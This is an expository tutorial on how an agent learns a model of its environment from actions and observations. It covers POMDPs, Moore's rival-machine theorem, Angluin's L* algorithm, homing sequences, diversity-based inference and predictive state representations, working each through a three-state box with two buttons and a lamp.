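# How an agent builds an internal model of its environment from its actions and observations

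## What it means to predict an experiment that was never run

An internal model, which many papers call a "world model", is anything in an agent that lets it predict what it would observe if it acted in a given way. A robot arm has one if it can predict where a cup will end up before pushing it. Control engineers and AI researchers have built such models for decades. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term is now also applied to learned simulators and video generators, and that even a program that only chooses actions may contain a model implicitly.

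An agent that builds its model from experience has only its actions and the observations that followed them. It never sees the process that connects the two. The model is mainly useful for predicting the results of actions the agent has not tried, because a good memory would serve nearly as well for actions it has already tried in the same circumstances.

### The agent and its environment

An interface consists of a set of actions the agent can take and a set of observations it can receive. The history h is the sequence of actions and observations so far, a₀o₁a₁o₂ and so on. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an environment as a function that takes a history and a next action and returns a probability for each possible next observation, written e(o | h, a). An agent is a function, called its policy, from histories to probabilities over actions. Neither definition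 specifies how the environment works internally. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) points out that those workings can be arbitrarily complicated, because the agent interacts with them only through actions and observations.

Multiplying the one-step probabilities together gives the probability of any run of observations, for any run of actions one cares to choose:

P(o₁ … oₖ | h, a₁ … aₖ) = e(o₁ | h, a₁) × e(o₂ | h a₁o₁, a₂) × …

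*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) calls this rule the environment channel, to distinguish it from the agent channel, which gives actions for observations. An experiment is a chosen sequence of actions together with the question of what the agent would observe. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) calls this a test. It treats the system itself as an infinite table with a row for every history and a column for every test, and defines a model as anything that can generate that table. An agent that cannot start over sees only one path through the table, however long it runs.

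Writers differ on how much structure a model needs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) uses "model", "hypothesis" and "environment" for the same concept, a probability distribution over observations given the past, and does not require an underlying mechanism. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a model to describe the hidden state of the world, how observations arise from it, and how actions change it. The first, broader definition is the safer starting point because it leaves open whether an agent that predicts well has found any mechanism.

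Most of the literature assumes a mechanism behind the interface, and the standard one is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, traces it to work by Åström in 1965. A POMDP has a set S of hidden states, a set A of actions, and a set O of observations. The starting state is drawn from a distribution P₀. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the agent then receives observation o with probability Ω(o | s′, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives o but never s. The usual version also has a reward for the agent to maximise, which is unnecessary when the only aim is to learn how the environment works.

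### A box with two buttons and a lamp

For example, a sealed box might have three hidden states, 0, 1 and 2. Button A moves the box from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 back to 0. Button B moves it in the opposite direction. A lamp on the lid is lit only in state 2. In the notation above, T(1 | 0, A) = 1, T(2 | 0, B) = 1, and so on, and Ω gives "lit" probability 1 in state 2 and probability 0 in the other states.

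Somebody who knows these rules but not the starting state can still predict by keeping a probability for each state. Zhu describes updating these probabilities in two steps, applying the transition rule before each new observation and Bayes' rule after it. Suppose each state starts with probability 1/3. The lamp is dark, which rules out state 2 and leaves states 0 and 1 with probability 1/2 each. After A is pressed, the box is equally likely to be in state 1 or 2, so the lamp has an even chance of being lit. If it lights, the box is certainly in state 2, and every later prediction is exact.

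Learning is the harder case, because there the agent does not know the rules. Suppose it presses A four times and then B four times, starting from state 0, and sees this (the bottom row is hidden from it):

| Press | start | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | dark | dark | lit | dark | dark | dark | lit | dark | dark |
| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

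Suppose the agent assumes that the box has at most three states, that pressing a given button in a given state always leads to the same next state, and that the lamp depends only on the state. The box starts in a dark state, 0. The first press of A left the lamp dark and the second lit it. If the first press had left the box in state 0, the second would have too, so the first press must have moved it to another dark state, 1. The second press then moved it from 1 to the lit state, 2. The third press moved it from 2 to a dark state. That state cannot be 1, because pressing A in state 1 lights the lamp and the fourth press did not. So A moves the box from 2 to 0, and the fourth press left it in 1.

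The same reasoning applies to the B presses. The first leaves the lamp dark and the second lights it, so the first cannot have left the box in 1. B therefore takes 1 to 0, and 0 to 2. The third press takes the box from 2 to a dark state, and the fourth leaves the lamp dark. If the third had led to 0, the fourth would have lit the lamp, so the third must have led to 1.

All six moves are now settled, so the agent can predict what the lamp does after a sequence it has never tried, such as A, A, B, A from state 0. The box goes to state 1, then to 2, back to 1, and to 2 again, so the lamp is lit. In the record, A never follows B. The prediction depends equally on the eight presses and the three assumptions.

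### Three kinds of question

Suppose the agent always alternates A and B. From state 0, the box then moves between states 0 and 1, and the lamp never lights. The prediction "It will be dark" is always correct and requires no knowledge of the box. This is an on-policy question, meaning one about action sequences that the agent's own policy produces. A predictor can do well on such questions by learning the policy along with the environment. Zhu makes a similar point about models trained on video without action labels, which average over whatever behaviour the footage contains.

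Baltieri and colleagues show that a model of an agent's interaction with its environment can be much smaller than a model of the environment itself. Their example environment has one hidden bit. One action resets the bit with a fair coin flip, the other holds it fixed, and each observation is a noisy reading of it. A model that predicts the results of arbitrary actions needs infinitely many states, because longer runs of holding keep producing new degrees of confidence about the bit. But when they connect a simple controller that holds only once or twice between resets, the combined stream of actions and observations needs only finitely many states. A compact representation learned from such a stream may therefore describe the agent and environment together and leave out most of what the environment could do.

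Off-policy questions concern sequences the policy does not produce, such as "what if I pressed A twice?" for the alternating agent. These questions are about the environment channel itself, and answering them from someone else's record can mislead. Suppose an operator can see inside the box, aims only to light the lamp, and starts from state 0 or state 1 with equal chance. The operator presses B from 0 and A from 1, and the lamp lights every time. A predictor fitted to the lamp and the buttons will learn that either button lights a dark lamp. An agent that relies on this and picks a button for itself will be wrong half the time, because its choice, unlike the operator's, carries no information about the hidden state.

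*Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls the resulting errors delusions, in which an agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about its task. Treating actions as interventions prevents these errors because the agent then learns only from the actions' effects. The errors also don't arise when nothing hidden influences both the actions and the observations. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, says that prediction and intervention coincide when the recorded history contains everything the policy used. An agent learning from its own presses, chosen from its own history, meets that condition, but it may still lack data on actions it never chose. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) therefore lists positivity, the requirement that each action have some chance of occurring, among the conditions for inferring causal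 effects from a record.

The third kind of question is about the environment as a whole. Is the lamp ever more than one press away? The answer for the box is no, and one needs both buttons' behaviour in the dark states to know it. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, give this kind a formal definition. Let M be the set of all possible environments and Y a set of possible answers. An environment-level query is a computable function

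q : M → Y

that assigns an answer to each environment. Whether one state is reachable from another is such a query, and so is the outcome of an experiment nobody ran. What happened on the agent's fourth press is not, since that depends on one trajectory. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, puts queries of this sort to agents after a period of free exploration.

The definition is broad enough to count "how many hidden states does it have?" as a query, because it applies to POMDPs with their hidden states included. A box with two identical copies of each of the three states would have six hidden states but behave exactly like the three-state box, so no amount of pressing could distinguish the two.

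Some questions about what would have happened can't be answered from the record, for a similar reason. Suppose the lamp lights at random, half the time, whichever button is pressed. In one box, an internal coin flip gives buttons A and B the same result, while in another it gives them opposite results. If I pressed A and the lamp lit, pressing B at that moment would also have lit it in the first box but not in the second. Yet every possible record of presses and results has the same probability in both boxes. *WhatIf* uses the same construction with continuous variables to prove the general point that data from actions actually taken can determine the distribution of outcomes for each action, but not the joint distribution of outcomes across different actions.

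### Two machines, one record

Without the assumption that the box has at most three states, the table of eight presses also fits a rival machine. The rival works like the original until someone first presses B, after which button A does nothing. It has six states, because each of the original three needs one version for before the first B and another for after. It fits the record because the record contains no A after a B. On the sequence A, A, B, A, the rival goes from state 0 to 1 to 2 to 1, and the final A leaves it there with the lamp dark. In the original, the lamp is lit after the final A.

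Edward Moore proved in 1956 that for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in some further experiment. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that this is because the rule one infers from the observations may be the complete rule of a small machine or part of the rule of a larger one. Experiments can show, for example, that a machine has at least three states, but not that it has only three.

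More data can rule out the rivals if it includes the right presses, but a policy may never produce them. An agent that only ever presses A cannot tell the original box from one in which B does nothing, even after a million presses. Poor coverage of the states isn't the cause, since the agent visits all three again and again.

Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, turn this into a theorem. They call two models equivalent relative to a policy when both give the same probability to the observations in every history the policy can generate. Suppose a learner starts with weights w and w′ on two such models. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability its model gave to the observations. These probabilities are equal, so the odds remain w to w′ however many observations the learner makes, and it cannot distinguish this from slow learning.

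Murjani and Patel's main example has two models and two actions, wait and run. In both models, waiting produces "left" or "right" with equal probability. Running repeats the first observation in the first model and produces another fair coin flip in the second. A policy that always waits reaches both states in which the first model stores its cue, but its observations can't show which model is true. A single run could distinguish the models. If the agent waits, sees "left" and then runs, the first model gives "right" a probability of zero, while the second gives it one half. Murjani and Patel also describe a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery, so the planner's records can never show whether lateness on that route persists. Sending one shipment straight after a delay would test this.

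Given two candidate models, an algorithm can search for the missing experiment. Murjani and Patel run both models side by side on the same actions and observations, list the pairs of states the models can reach together, and check each pair for an action on which their predictions differ. This procedure agreed with brute-force enumeration on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried. Earlier guarantees for learning from fixed records rely on the assumption that the policy's data can be used to distinguish the relevant states. That assumption failed in three of their four test environments, and adding the experiment found by the search made it hold in all three.

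Occasionally trying the neglected action helps, though less than one might expect. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) constructs a predictor whose excess error is δ under the agent's own policy and δ/ρ when the actions vary freely, where ρ measures how much the agent's actions vary in the direction they vary least. If ρ is 0.01, an error too small to notice in ordinary operation becomes a hundred times larger for a planner that considers unusual actions. As the policy approaches a fixed routine, ρ goes to zero and the ratio of the two errors grows without limit.

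Searching for a missing experiment requires two models to compare. Murjani and Patel leave open the case where the candidates are a whole class that nobody has listed. An agent facing a sealed box for the first time is in roughly that position, because it has to come up with both the candidate machines and the presses that would distinguish them.

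## Learning a finite machine by pressing its buttons

In Edward Moore's 1956 paper of thought experiments, an experimenter presses the buttons of a sealed machine, reads its output, and tries to work out what is inside. Moore's theorem about rival machines shows that the experimenter cannot, in general, be certain of the answer. This limit no longer applies if the experimenter knows that the machine has at most n states, because there are only finitely many such machines, and some short sequence of presses will distinguish any two that behave differently.

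In a machine with r states, no two of which behave alike, r − 1 presses are always enough to tell any two states apart (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Automata, experiments with*). Two machines with n states each can be treated as one machine with 2n states and two possible starting points, so 2n − 1 presses are enough to reveal any difference in their behavior. For example, if a two-button box has at most three states and can be reset to its starting state, an experimenter can try all 32 sequences of five presses, reading the lamp throughout, and learn how the box will respond to any sequence of presses.

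Without the guarantee, another machine could behave exactly like the three-state box for a million presses after each reset and then leave its lamp dark for good. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics reports that no algorithm can identify every machine whose number of states is unknown, though a large share of such machines can be identified. Rivest and Schapire's *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* (1994) recounts a weaker result that E. Mark Gold proved in 1967. A learner that keeps revising its guess can eventually settle on the right finite machine, but it gets no signal when it has done so.

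### The L* algorithm

Trying every sequence soon becomes impractical. A machine with ten states and two buttons already has 524,288 sequences of the required length. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, chooses its experiments based on earlier results and needs far fewer. *Inferring Automata and its Application to Compositional Verification* (Easwaran, 2005) describes the algorithm in full.

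L* assumes a teacher who answers two kinds of question. In a membership question, the learner asks what the lamp shows after a given sequence of presses from the starting state. The learner can answer this without the teacher by resetting the box and pressing the buttons. In an equivalence question, the learner proposes a complete machine, and the teacher either confirms that it behaves like the box or gives a counterexample, a sequence of presses on which the two differ.

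The learner records the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a sequence of presses from the start, each column for a further sequence pressed after it, and each entry gives the lamp's final reading. Two sequences with different rows must have led to different states. Some rows belong to a chosen set of sequences, which represent the states found so far. The rest belong to these sequences with one more press added.

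The learner can build a machine from the table once the table is closed and consistent. It is closed if every row matches the row of some chosen sequence, so every press leads to a state already in the table. It is consistent if any two chosen sequences with the same row still have matching rows when the same press is added to both. Otherwise, that press would lead from one state to two different states.

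The three-state box starts in state 0, and the learner starts with the empty sequence as its only chosen sequence and its only column. The lamp is dark at the start, dark after A, and lit after B. No chosen sequence has a lit row to match B's, so the table isn't closed. The learner adds B to the chosen set and tries BA and BB, and the lamp is dark after both. The table is now closed and consistent. It gives a machine with one dark state and one lit state, where the lamp lights only when B is pressed in the dark state.

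That machine is wrong. The teacher might reply with AA, which lights the lamp on the real box but not on the proposed machine. The learner adds A and AA to the chosen set and tries AB, AAA and AAB. The empty sequence and A now have the same row, dark, yet one more A lights the lamp only after A. To repair this inconsistency, the learner adds a column for one extra press of A:

| Presses from the start | Lamp | Lamp after one more A | Hidden state |
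|---|---|---|---|
| none | dark | dark | 0 |
| A | dark | lit | 1 |
| B | lit | dark | 2 |
| AA | lit | dark | 2 |
| AB | dark | dark | 0 |
| BA | dark | dark | 0 |
| BB | dark | lit | 1 |
| AAA | dark | dark | 0 |
| AAB | dark | lit | 1 |

The learner never sees the last column, but the two columns of readings already sort the sequences correctly. The table is closed and consistent, and the machine it gives matches the box. Learning it took 14 different sequences, counting the empty one, and two equivalence questions.

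Each repair adds at least one new kind of row, and a table can't have more kinds of row than the machine has states. The learner therefore makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals for a machine with n states. Easwaran shows that, for a fixed set of buttons, the table's size grows no faster than mn², where m is the length of the longest counterexample.

Rivest and Schapire later reduced the number of membership questions to roughly n² + n log m. Their learner replaces the opening presses of a counterexample with the chosen sequence that the proposed machine treats as equivalent, then runs the result on the box. The box gives its true answer when no presses are replaced and the proposed machine's wrong answer when all of them are, so the answer must change somewhere in between, and a binary search finds where. For the counterexample AA, replacing the first A with the empty sequence changes the answer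 from "lit" to "dark", so the remaining press, A, is the column the table was missing.

An agent alone with a box has no teacher to ask whether its model is equivalent to the box. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* replaces the teacher with a long random walk. If the walk passes through every state, the learner can finish with a correct machine. The walk's length must be on the order of the machine's cover time, the number of random presses it typically takes to visit every state. The three-state box takes only a few presses. If random presses almost never reach some state, the walk would have to be too long to be a practical substitute for the teacher.

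### Doing without a reset

L* also needs to return the machine to its starting state before each question, which a robot exploring a building can't do. *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (Rivest and Schapire, 1989) shows how to learn the machine without resetting it. Every finite machine has a homing sequence, which is a fixed sequence of presses whose readings reveal which state the machine has ended in, wherever it started.

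For the three-state box, a single press of A is a homing sequence if the agent reads the lamp before and after it. "Dark, dark" means the box went from state 0 to 1, "dark, lit" means it went from 1 to 2, and "lit, dark" means it went from 2 to 0. The agent needs the earlier reading because a dark lamp after the press could mean either state 0 or state 1.

A homing sequence lets the agent identify its current state but not choose it, so the agent runs several copies of L* at once, with a separate table for each pattern of readings. Suppose it presses A and sees "dark, dark". It turns to the table for that pattern, whose starting state is in fact state 1, and works on the next unanswered question there, perhaps what the lamp shows after BB. It presses B twice and the lamp lights. It then presses A again and sees "lit, dark", so it switches to a different table for the next question. There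 are at most n tables, so by the time the agent has answered n times as many questions as one table could need, at least one table must be complete.

An agent that doesn't know the machine doesn't know a homing sequence for it either, so it begins with a guess. If the guess gives the same readings for two different final states, one table will mix results from both, and eventually the same presses will produce conflicting answers. The agent then extends its guess with the presses that exposed the conflict and starts again. Each extension separates final states that previously gave the same readings. For a known machine, Easwaran shows that a similar construction never needs a sequence much longer than (n − 1)² presses.

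With probability at least 1 − δ, Rivest and Schapire's algorithm finds the correct machine in time polynomial in the machine's size, the length of the longest counterexample, and log(1/δ). It still needs a teacher to supply counterexamples unless the machine is a permutation automaton, in which no button sends two different states to the same state. The three-state box is a permutation automaton, and its homing readings show where it started as well as where it ended.

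All this assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. If it can't, it will eventually enter a set of states it can't leave, and from then on it can learn only about those states.

### Counting experiments instead of states

A table with a row for every state is impractical for a Rubik's Cube, which has about 10¹⁹ states. The diversity-based method of Rivest and Schapire counts classes of equivalent experiments instead. Two experiments are equivalent if they give the same result from every state. On the three-state box, "press A twice and read the lamp" is equivalent to "press B and read the lamp", and "press A, then B, and read the lamp" is equivalent to reading the lamp now. Every experiment on the box falls into one of three classes: the lamp now, the lamp after A, and the lamp after B. The number of classes is the machine's diversity, D.

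With three classes and three states, the box gains nothing. A register of n bits gains a great deal. The robot sees only the leftmost bit, and can flip it or rotate the register left or right. There are 2ⁿ states but only 2n classes, one for the value of each bit and one for its opposite. In general, for a machine with a set Q of states in which no two behave alike,

log₂|Q| ≤ D ≤ 2^|Q|

Each state has its own pattern of yes and no answers across the D classes, so there can be at most 2ᴰ states. Each class corresponds to the set of states that give the answer yes, so there can be at most 2^|Q| classes. Some machines reach this limit, and for them D is exponentially larger than the number of states. Dana Angluin and Neal Young independently noticed that, for a machine with one lamp, D is the number of states in the smallest machine that lights its lamp for the same sequences read backwards.

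The classes can also be used to run the model. Rivest and Schapire's update graph has a node for each class, which holds the current answer to the experiments in that class. On the box, pressing A gives "now" the old value of "after A". It gives "after A" the old value of "after B", because pressing A twice is equivalent to pressing B. It gives "after B" the old value of "now", because B undoes A. In state 0 the three values are dark, dark and lit. After A they are dark, lit and dark, which is correct for state 1. An agent that has the graph and the current values can predict every experiment without naming a state.

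To build the graph, the agent compares each new experiment with the ones it already has. A single state where the results differ proves that two experiments are not equivalent, but the agent can only grow more confident, over many trials, that they are equivalent. The comparison is difficult because running one experiment changes the state from which the other should have started. For permutation automata, the agent can use the part of the graph it has already built to reach a point where its current observation is the result of one experiment, so it has to run only the other.

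The agent must also reach a state where the results differ. Rivest and Schapire prove that a random walk of 2|B|D⁴ ln D steps, where |B| is the number of buttons, ends in such a state with probability at least 1/(2D). The agent can make the chance of error as small as it likes by repeating the walk. Much shorter walks worked in practice.

They tried the method on five simulated environments, and had already given the results in the 1987 version of *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*. The times are for a DEC MicroVax, a small computer of the period, and each row gives the faster of the versions they ran:

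| Environment | States | Diversity | Actions taken | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little Prince | 4 | 4 | 303 | 0.1 |
| Car Radio | 27 | 9 | 27,695 | 3.7 |
| 5 × 5 Grid | about 10¹¹ | 27 | 583,195 | 90.4 |
| Rubik's Cube | about 10¹⁹ | 54 | 58,311 | 126.3 |
| 32-bit register | 2³² | 64 | 52,436 | 18.3 |

The Little Prince walks round a tiny planet with a rose and a volcano. In the grid, the robot paints squares and scrambles their colours as it moves. With the cube, the robot saw only three of the 54 tiles at a time and visited about one state in 10¹⁴. It could still predict the rest because turning a face moves tiles in the same way whatever their colours.

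The proof doesn't cover the car radio or the grid, where storing a station or painting a square destroys information. For these, Rivest and Schapire used a different technique. If the agent keeps repeating any sequence of actions, the readings settle into a cycle of at most D repetitions. Once the agent knows the cycle, it can predict one experiment's result and run the other. This worked on both environments but has no general guarantee. They also list environments their methods handle badly, including grids with walls, radios with an on–off switch, and anything noisy.

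Noise was one reason to try a neural network. In 1989, Mozer and Bachrach, in *Discovering the Structure of a Reactive Environment by Exploration*, built the update graph as a network with one unit for each node and a separate matrix of connection strengths for each action. If x(t) is the list of unit values at time t, then taking action a gives

x(t) = Wₐ x(t − 1)

The network took random actions, predicted each sensation, and adjusted its connections when it was wrong. In a world of three rooms, each with a light and a switch, it learned the update graph after about 6,000 steps when the training rule pushed each unit to copy exactly one other unit, though it failed from some starting weights. Without that constraint it succeeded every time, in about 300 steps, but the resulting connections were hard to read, partly because the network had found a smaller model. That model used three units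 instead of six by letting a connection reverse a value.

The unconstrained network needed a median of 8,167 actions to learn the car radio, compared with 27,695 for Rivest and Schapire's algorithm. The network failed on a world of 32 rooms, which is equivalent to the 32-bit register, while the older algorithm succeeded. Mozer and Bachrach attributed the failure to random exploration, which takes too long to search so many states.

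### Why watching is harder than pressing

The methods so far let the learner choose the presses. A learner that has only somebody else's record faces a much harder problem, and Rivest and Schapire cite three results on how hard it is. Gold and Angluin proved in 1978 that finding a machine of at most n states that fits a given record is NP-complete, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved that, if P ≠ NP, even finding a machine close in size to the smallest one is infeasible. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved, on the stronger assumption that certain cryptographic functions are secure, that predicting the outputs is infeasible even if the learner can use something other than a finite machine.

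Easwaran's version of Gold's proof traces the difficulty to missing entries in the L* table. The table is blank wherever the record does not supply an entry, and the learner must fill the blanks so that the table is closed. Deciding whether this is possible can be as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. A learner with access to the box avoids this problem by pressing the buttons for each missing entry and reading the lamp.

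These are worst-case results. If each state's lamp reading is assigned at random, a learner that only watches random presses can efficiently learn to predict most machines, whatever the transitions between their states.

Pressing buttons is not always enough to learn a machine, either. A combination lock might have two buttons and a lamp that lights only after the right sequence of 20 presses. There are more than a million possible combinations, and trying a wrong one reveals almost nothing about the right one. L* can learn such a machine only because the teacher's counterexample contains the combination. An agent without a teacher has practically no way to distinguish the machine from one whose lamp never lights.

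Learning the lock becomes manageable if the agent can see its tumblers. Rivest and Schapire study machines with n visible lamps, where pressing a button sets each lamp to the previous value of some lamp. For each button and lamp, the agent keeps a list of the lamps whose value might be the one copied. If two lamps on a list currently differ, the agent can rule out at least one of them by pressing the button.

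When all the lamps on each list agree, the agent must first make them differ, using buttons whose effects it doesn't yet fully know. It can search for the shortest sequence of presses that might work, given its current lists. Rivest and Schapire prove that this sequence always works, because any uncertainty that could make it fail would have allowed a shorter informative experiment. The agent needs at most n such experiments for each button and about |B|n² presses in all. A version of the combination lock shows that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

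Engineers run into the same obstacles when they use automata learning to recover a model of real software from its responses. Resetting a running system for every question can be impractical or impossible. Programs also handle numbers and text, while most learning algorithms can handle only yes-or-no values or checks of whether two values are equal. A newer algorithm, hW-inference, works without a reset by using a homing sequence h and a set W of sequences that tell states apart. On a supermarket scanner system, the number of inputs it needed varied considerably with the size of W. It can run forever on some machines, but a modified version always stops if it starts with a correct homing sequence.

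## Using predicted experiments as the state

Rivest and Schapire's update graph tracks a machine by storing the current answers to a few experiments, but it works only when those answers are certain. In 2001 Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed the predictive state representation (PSR), a version for environments that behave randomly. It replaces each yes-or-no answer with a probability, such as a probability of 1/2 that the lamp would light if the agent pressed A now. A short list of these probabilities summarizes the agent's whole history.

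### Histories in rows, experiments in columns

Singh and colleagues derive PSRs from the infinite table of histories and experiments described earlier, which they call the system-dynamics matrix. An experiment here specifies observations as well as actions, for example "press A and see the lamp dark, then press A and see it lit". The entry in the row for history h and the column for experiment t is p(t | h), the probability that the agent would see the observations in t if it took the actions in t after h.

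The table below shows a small part of the matrix for the three-state box, with each starting state equally likely. The agent has one extra action, "look", which shows the lamp and changes nothing, so "lamp now" also counts as an experiment.

| History | Look: lit | A: lit | B: lit | A: dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| look: dark | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| look: dark, then A: lit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
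| look: dark, then A: dark | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| look: dark, then B: dark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, the last column is the sum of the first and third. Every column in the rest of the infinite matrix is likewise a fixed weighted sum of "look: lit", "A: lit" and "B: lit". The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of columns whose weighted sums give all the others, so this matrix has rank 3. These three columns are a set of core experiments, and their current probabilities are the predictive state. Other sets of three columns would also work.

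Let n, a and b be the probabilities that the lamp is lit now, after A, and after B. They always add up to 1, because exactly one of the three experiments succeeds in each hidden state. To update them after taking action a′ and seeing o, the agent uses the definition of conditional probability for each core experiment q:

p(q | h a′o) = p(a′oq | h) / p(a′o | h)

The top and bottom of the fraction are themselves entries in the matrix, so the agent can compute both from the core probabilities it already has. If it presses A and the lamp lights, the new state is (1, 0, 0). If the lamp stays dark, the state changes from (n, a, b) to

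(0, b, n) / (n + b)

The values move between entries as in the update graph, except that the dark lamp rules out *a*. If the values are (0, 1/2, 1/2) and the agent presses A but the lamp stays dark, they become (0, 1, 0), so the agent is sure that pressing A again will light it.

### Predicting long experiments from short ones

For any experiment t there is a list of weights m(t), the same for every history, that turns the core probabilities into a prediction. The weights for a long experiment come from multiplying those for its steps:

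m(a₁o₁ … aₖoₖ) = M(a₁o₁) × … × M(aₖ₋₁oₖ₋₁) × m(aₖoₖ)

Here M(ao) is a matrix of the weights for "take action a, see o, then run a core experiment", with one column for each core experiment. An agent with these weights and those for single steps can predict an experiment of any length. On the box, the experiment "A: dark, A: lit, B: dark, A: lit" has weights (0, 0, 1), so its probability is b. From state 0 that probability is 1, which matches the agent's earlier prediction from working out the hidden states.

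All this depends on assuming that the rank is finite, just as Moore's problem assumes a limit of n states. The rival box, in which the first press of B disables A, has rank 6, so an agent that assumes rank 3 has ruled it out in advance. The agent must still try each action followed by each core experiment, so a record in which A never follows B leaves some of the weights unknown. As with the number of states, data can set a minimum for the rank but not a maximum.

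A POMDP with k hidden states has rank at most k, because each row is an average of k rows, one for each hidden state, weighted by how likely that state is. But a process of rank k can need more than k hidden states. Singh and colleagues cite a process of rank 3, constructed by Herbert Jaeger, that no POMDP with finitely many states can reproduce. A PSR can reproduce it because its weights, unlike a POMDP's probabilities, can be negative.

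Negative weights also turn up in quite ordinary problems. Littman, Sutton and Singh devised one with five hidden states in a row. "Float" moves the environment one place left or right with equal chance, or leaves it where it is if that would take it off the end, and always shows 0. "Reset" moves it to the right-hand end, and shows 1 only if it was already there. The core experiments are to float zero, one, two, three or four times and then reset. From the right-hand end, their chances of showing 1 are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375. The chance after five floats is

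0.0625(1) − 0.0625(0.5) − 0.75(0.5) + 0.75(0.375) + 1(0.375) = 0.3125

An agent can learn these weights from runs with up to five floats. To make predictions for six floats, it drops the first number from the list, adds 0.3125 at the end, and applies the same weights again. Repeating this step works for any number of floats. The predictions keep changing with each further run of floats, so the matrix has infinitely many different rows even though its rank is 5. A model that uses only the last n steps fails here for every n, because after n floats those steps no longer show how long ago the last reset was.

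However, linear prediction can require many experiments. Rivest and Schapire needed only 2k classes of experiments for a rotating register of k bits, but a linear PSR needs 2ᵏ core experiments. The probability that two bits are both 1 is not a weighted sum of their separate probabilities, so each combination of bits needs its own entry. Singh and colleagues report that k + 1 experiments are enough if the prediction rule can be nonlinear.

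A predictive state also leaves out anything that no experiment can reveal, which matters if the agent's goal depends on it. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) describes an agent that earns rewards by picking up a load at one end of a corridor and dropping it at the other. The agent can see what kind of place it is in but not whether it is carrying anything. The corridor has ten hidden states but only rank 5, because the load doesn't affect any future observation. The predictive state therefore doesn't record whether the agent is carrying the load, so the agent can't use it to work out which action will earn a reward.

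### Learning the weights from runs

Early methods searched for core experiments and then estimated the weights. Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon (2009), in *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations*, avoid choosing a minimal set. Their agent starts with a large collection of candidate experiments and sorts histories into groups. From its runs it estimates a matrix P, which gives the joint probability of each group of histories and the success of each experiment. For every action a and observation o, it also estimates a matrix P(ao), in which that step comes between the history and the experiment.

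The agent then applies singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the few directions in which the entries of a matrix vary most. It keeps the n strongest directions of P, as the columns of a matrix U, and treats the rest as noise. The state b is a list of n mixtures of experiment probabilities, and the update for each action and observation is

B(ao) = Uᵀ P(ao) (Uᵀ P)⁺

where ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, so this amounts to a least-squares regression. Given a starting state b₁ and a vector b∞ that converts a state into a total probability, the agent predicts any run of observations for any run of actions:

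P(o₁ … oₖ | a₁ … aₖ) = b∞ᵀ B(aₖoₖ) … B(a₁o₁) b₁

If the rank is finite and the chosen histories and experiments are varied enough to reveal it, the estimates converge to the true model, up to a change of coordinates. Expectation-maximisation, the usual way of fitting a POMDP, has no such guarantee because it can stop at a poor solution that small adjustments don't improve.

Boots and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a square arena, 45 units across, with brightly coloured walls and an obstacle in the middle. The robot's only input was raw images from a 16 × 16 pixel camera, each made up of 768 numbers. At each step it could move forward one unit or stay, and turn 15 degrees either way or not at all, with some random error. For training, it made 10,000 runs of seven random actions, with each run starting from a random position. The first three steps of a run served as the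 history, the fourth as the step in between, and the last three as the experiment. Because almost no image occurs twice, the algorithm used each image's similarity to sample images instead of counting exact matches.

The learned state had five numbers, the fewest that gave good plans. Histories from neighbouring parts of the arena ended up close together in this five-dimensional space, although the robot never received its position. The researchers then had the robot plan how to face the blue wall at close range, using only the learned model. It succeeded in 78 of 100 trials from random starts. In the other 22 it got stuck, typically alternating between left and right turns. In results the same team published later, the robot took an average of 22.8 actions to reach the goal, compared with 12.8 for a shortest path computed from its true position and 291.5 for random actions.

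Planning is a demanding test of a model because the planner considers action sequences that never occurred in training. But training was easier here than it would be for a real robot, because random starting positions provided views from all over the arena without the robot having to travel. An agent that can't be reset can cut one long run into pieces and treat each as a fresh start, but its estimates are then only approximate because earlier actions influence which histories come later.

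An agent can also bias its estimates by reacting to what it sees while collecting data. Bowling, McCracken and colleagues (2006), in *Learning predictive state representations using non-blind policies*, point out that most PSR methods assume a "blind" policy, which chooses actions without regard to the observations. Suppose an agent starts the three-state box in a random state and presses A. It presses A again if the lamp is dark and B if it is lit. Among the runs in which it pressed A twice, the lamp goes "dark, lit" half the time, but the true probability for two presses of A is 1/3. The estimate is too high because the policy excludes every run in which the first press lit the lamp. Estimating one step at a time removes the error, since the first press leaves the lamp dark with probability 2/3, the second then lights it with probability 1/2, and the product is 1/3. Bowling and colleagues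 give corrections for both known and unknown policies. They also show that a policy that reacts to observations can reduce the data the agent needs, if it chooses its experiments well.

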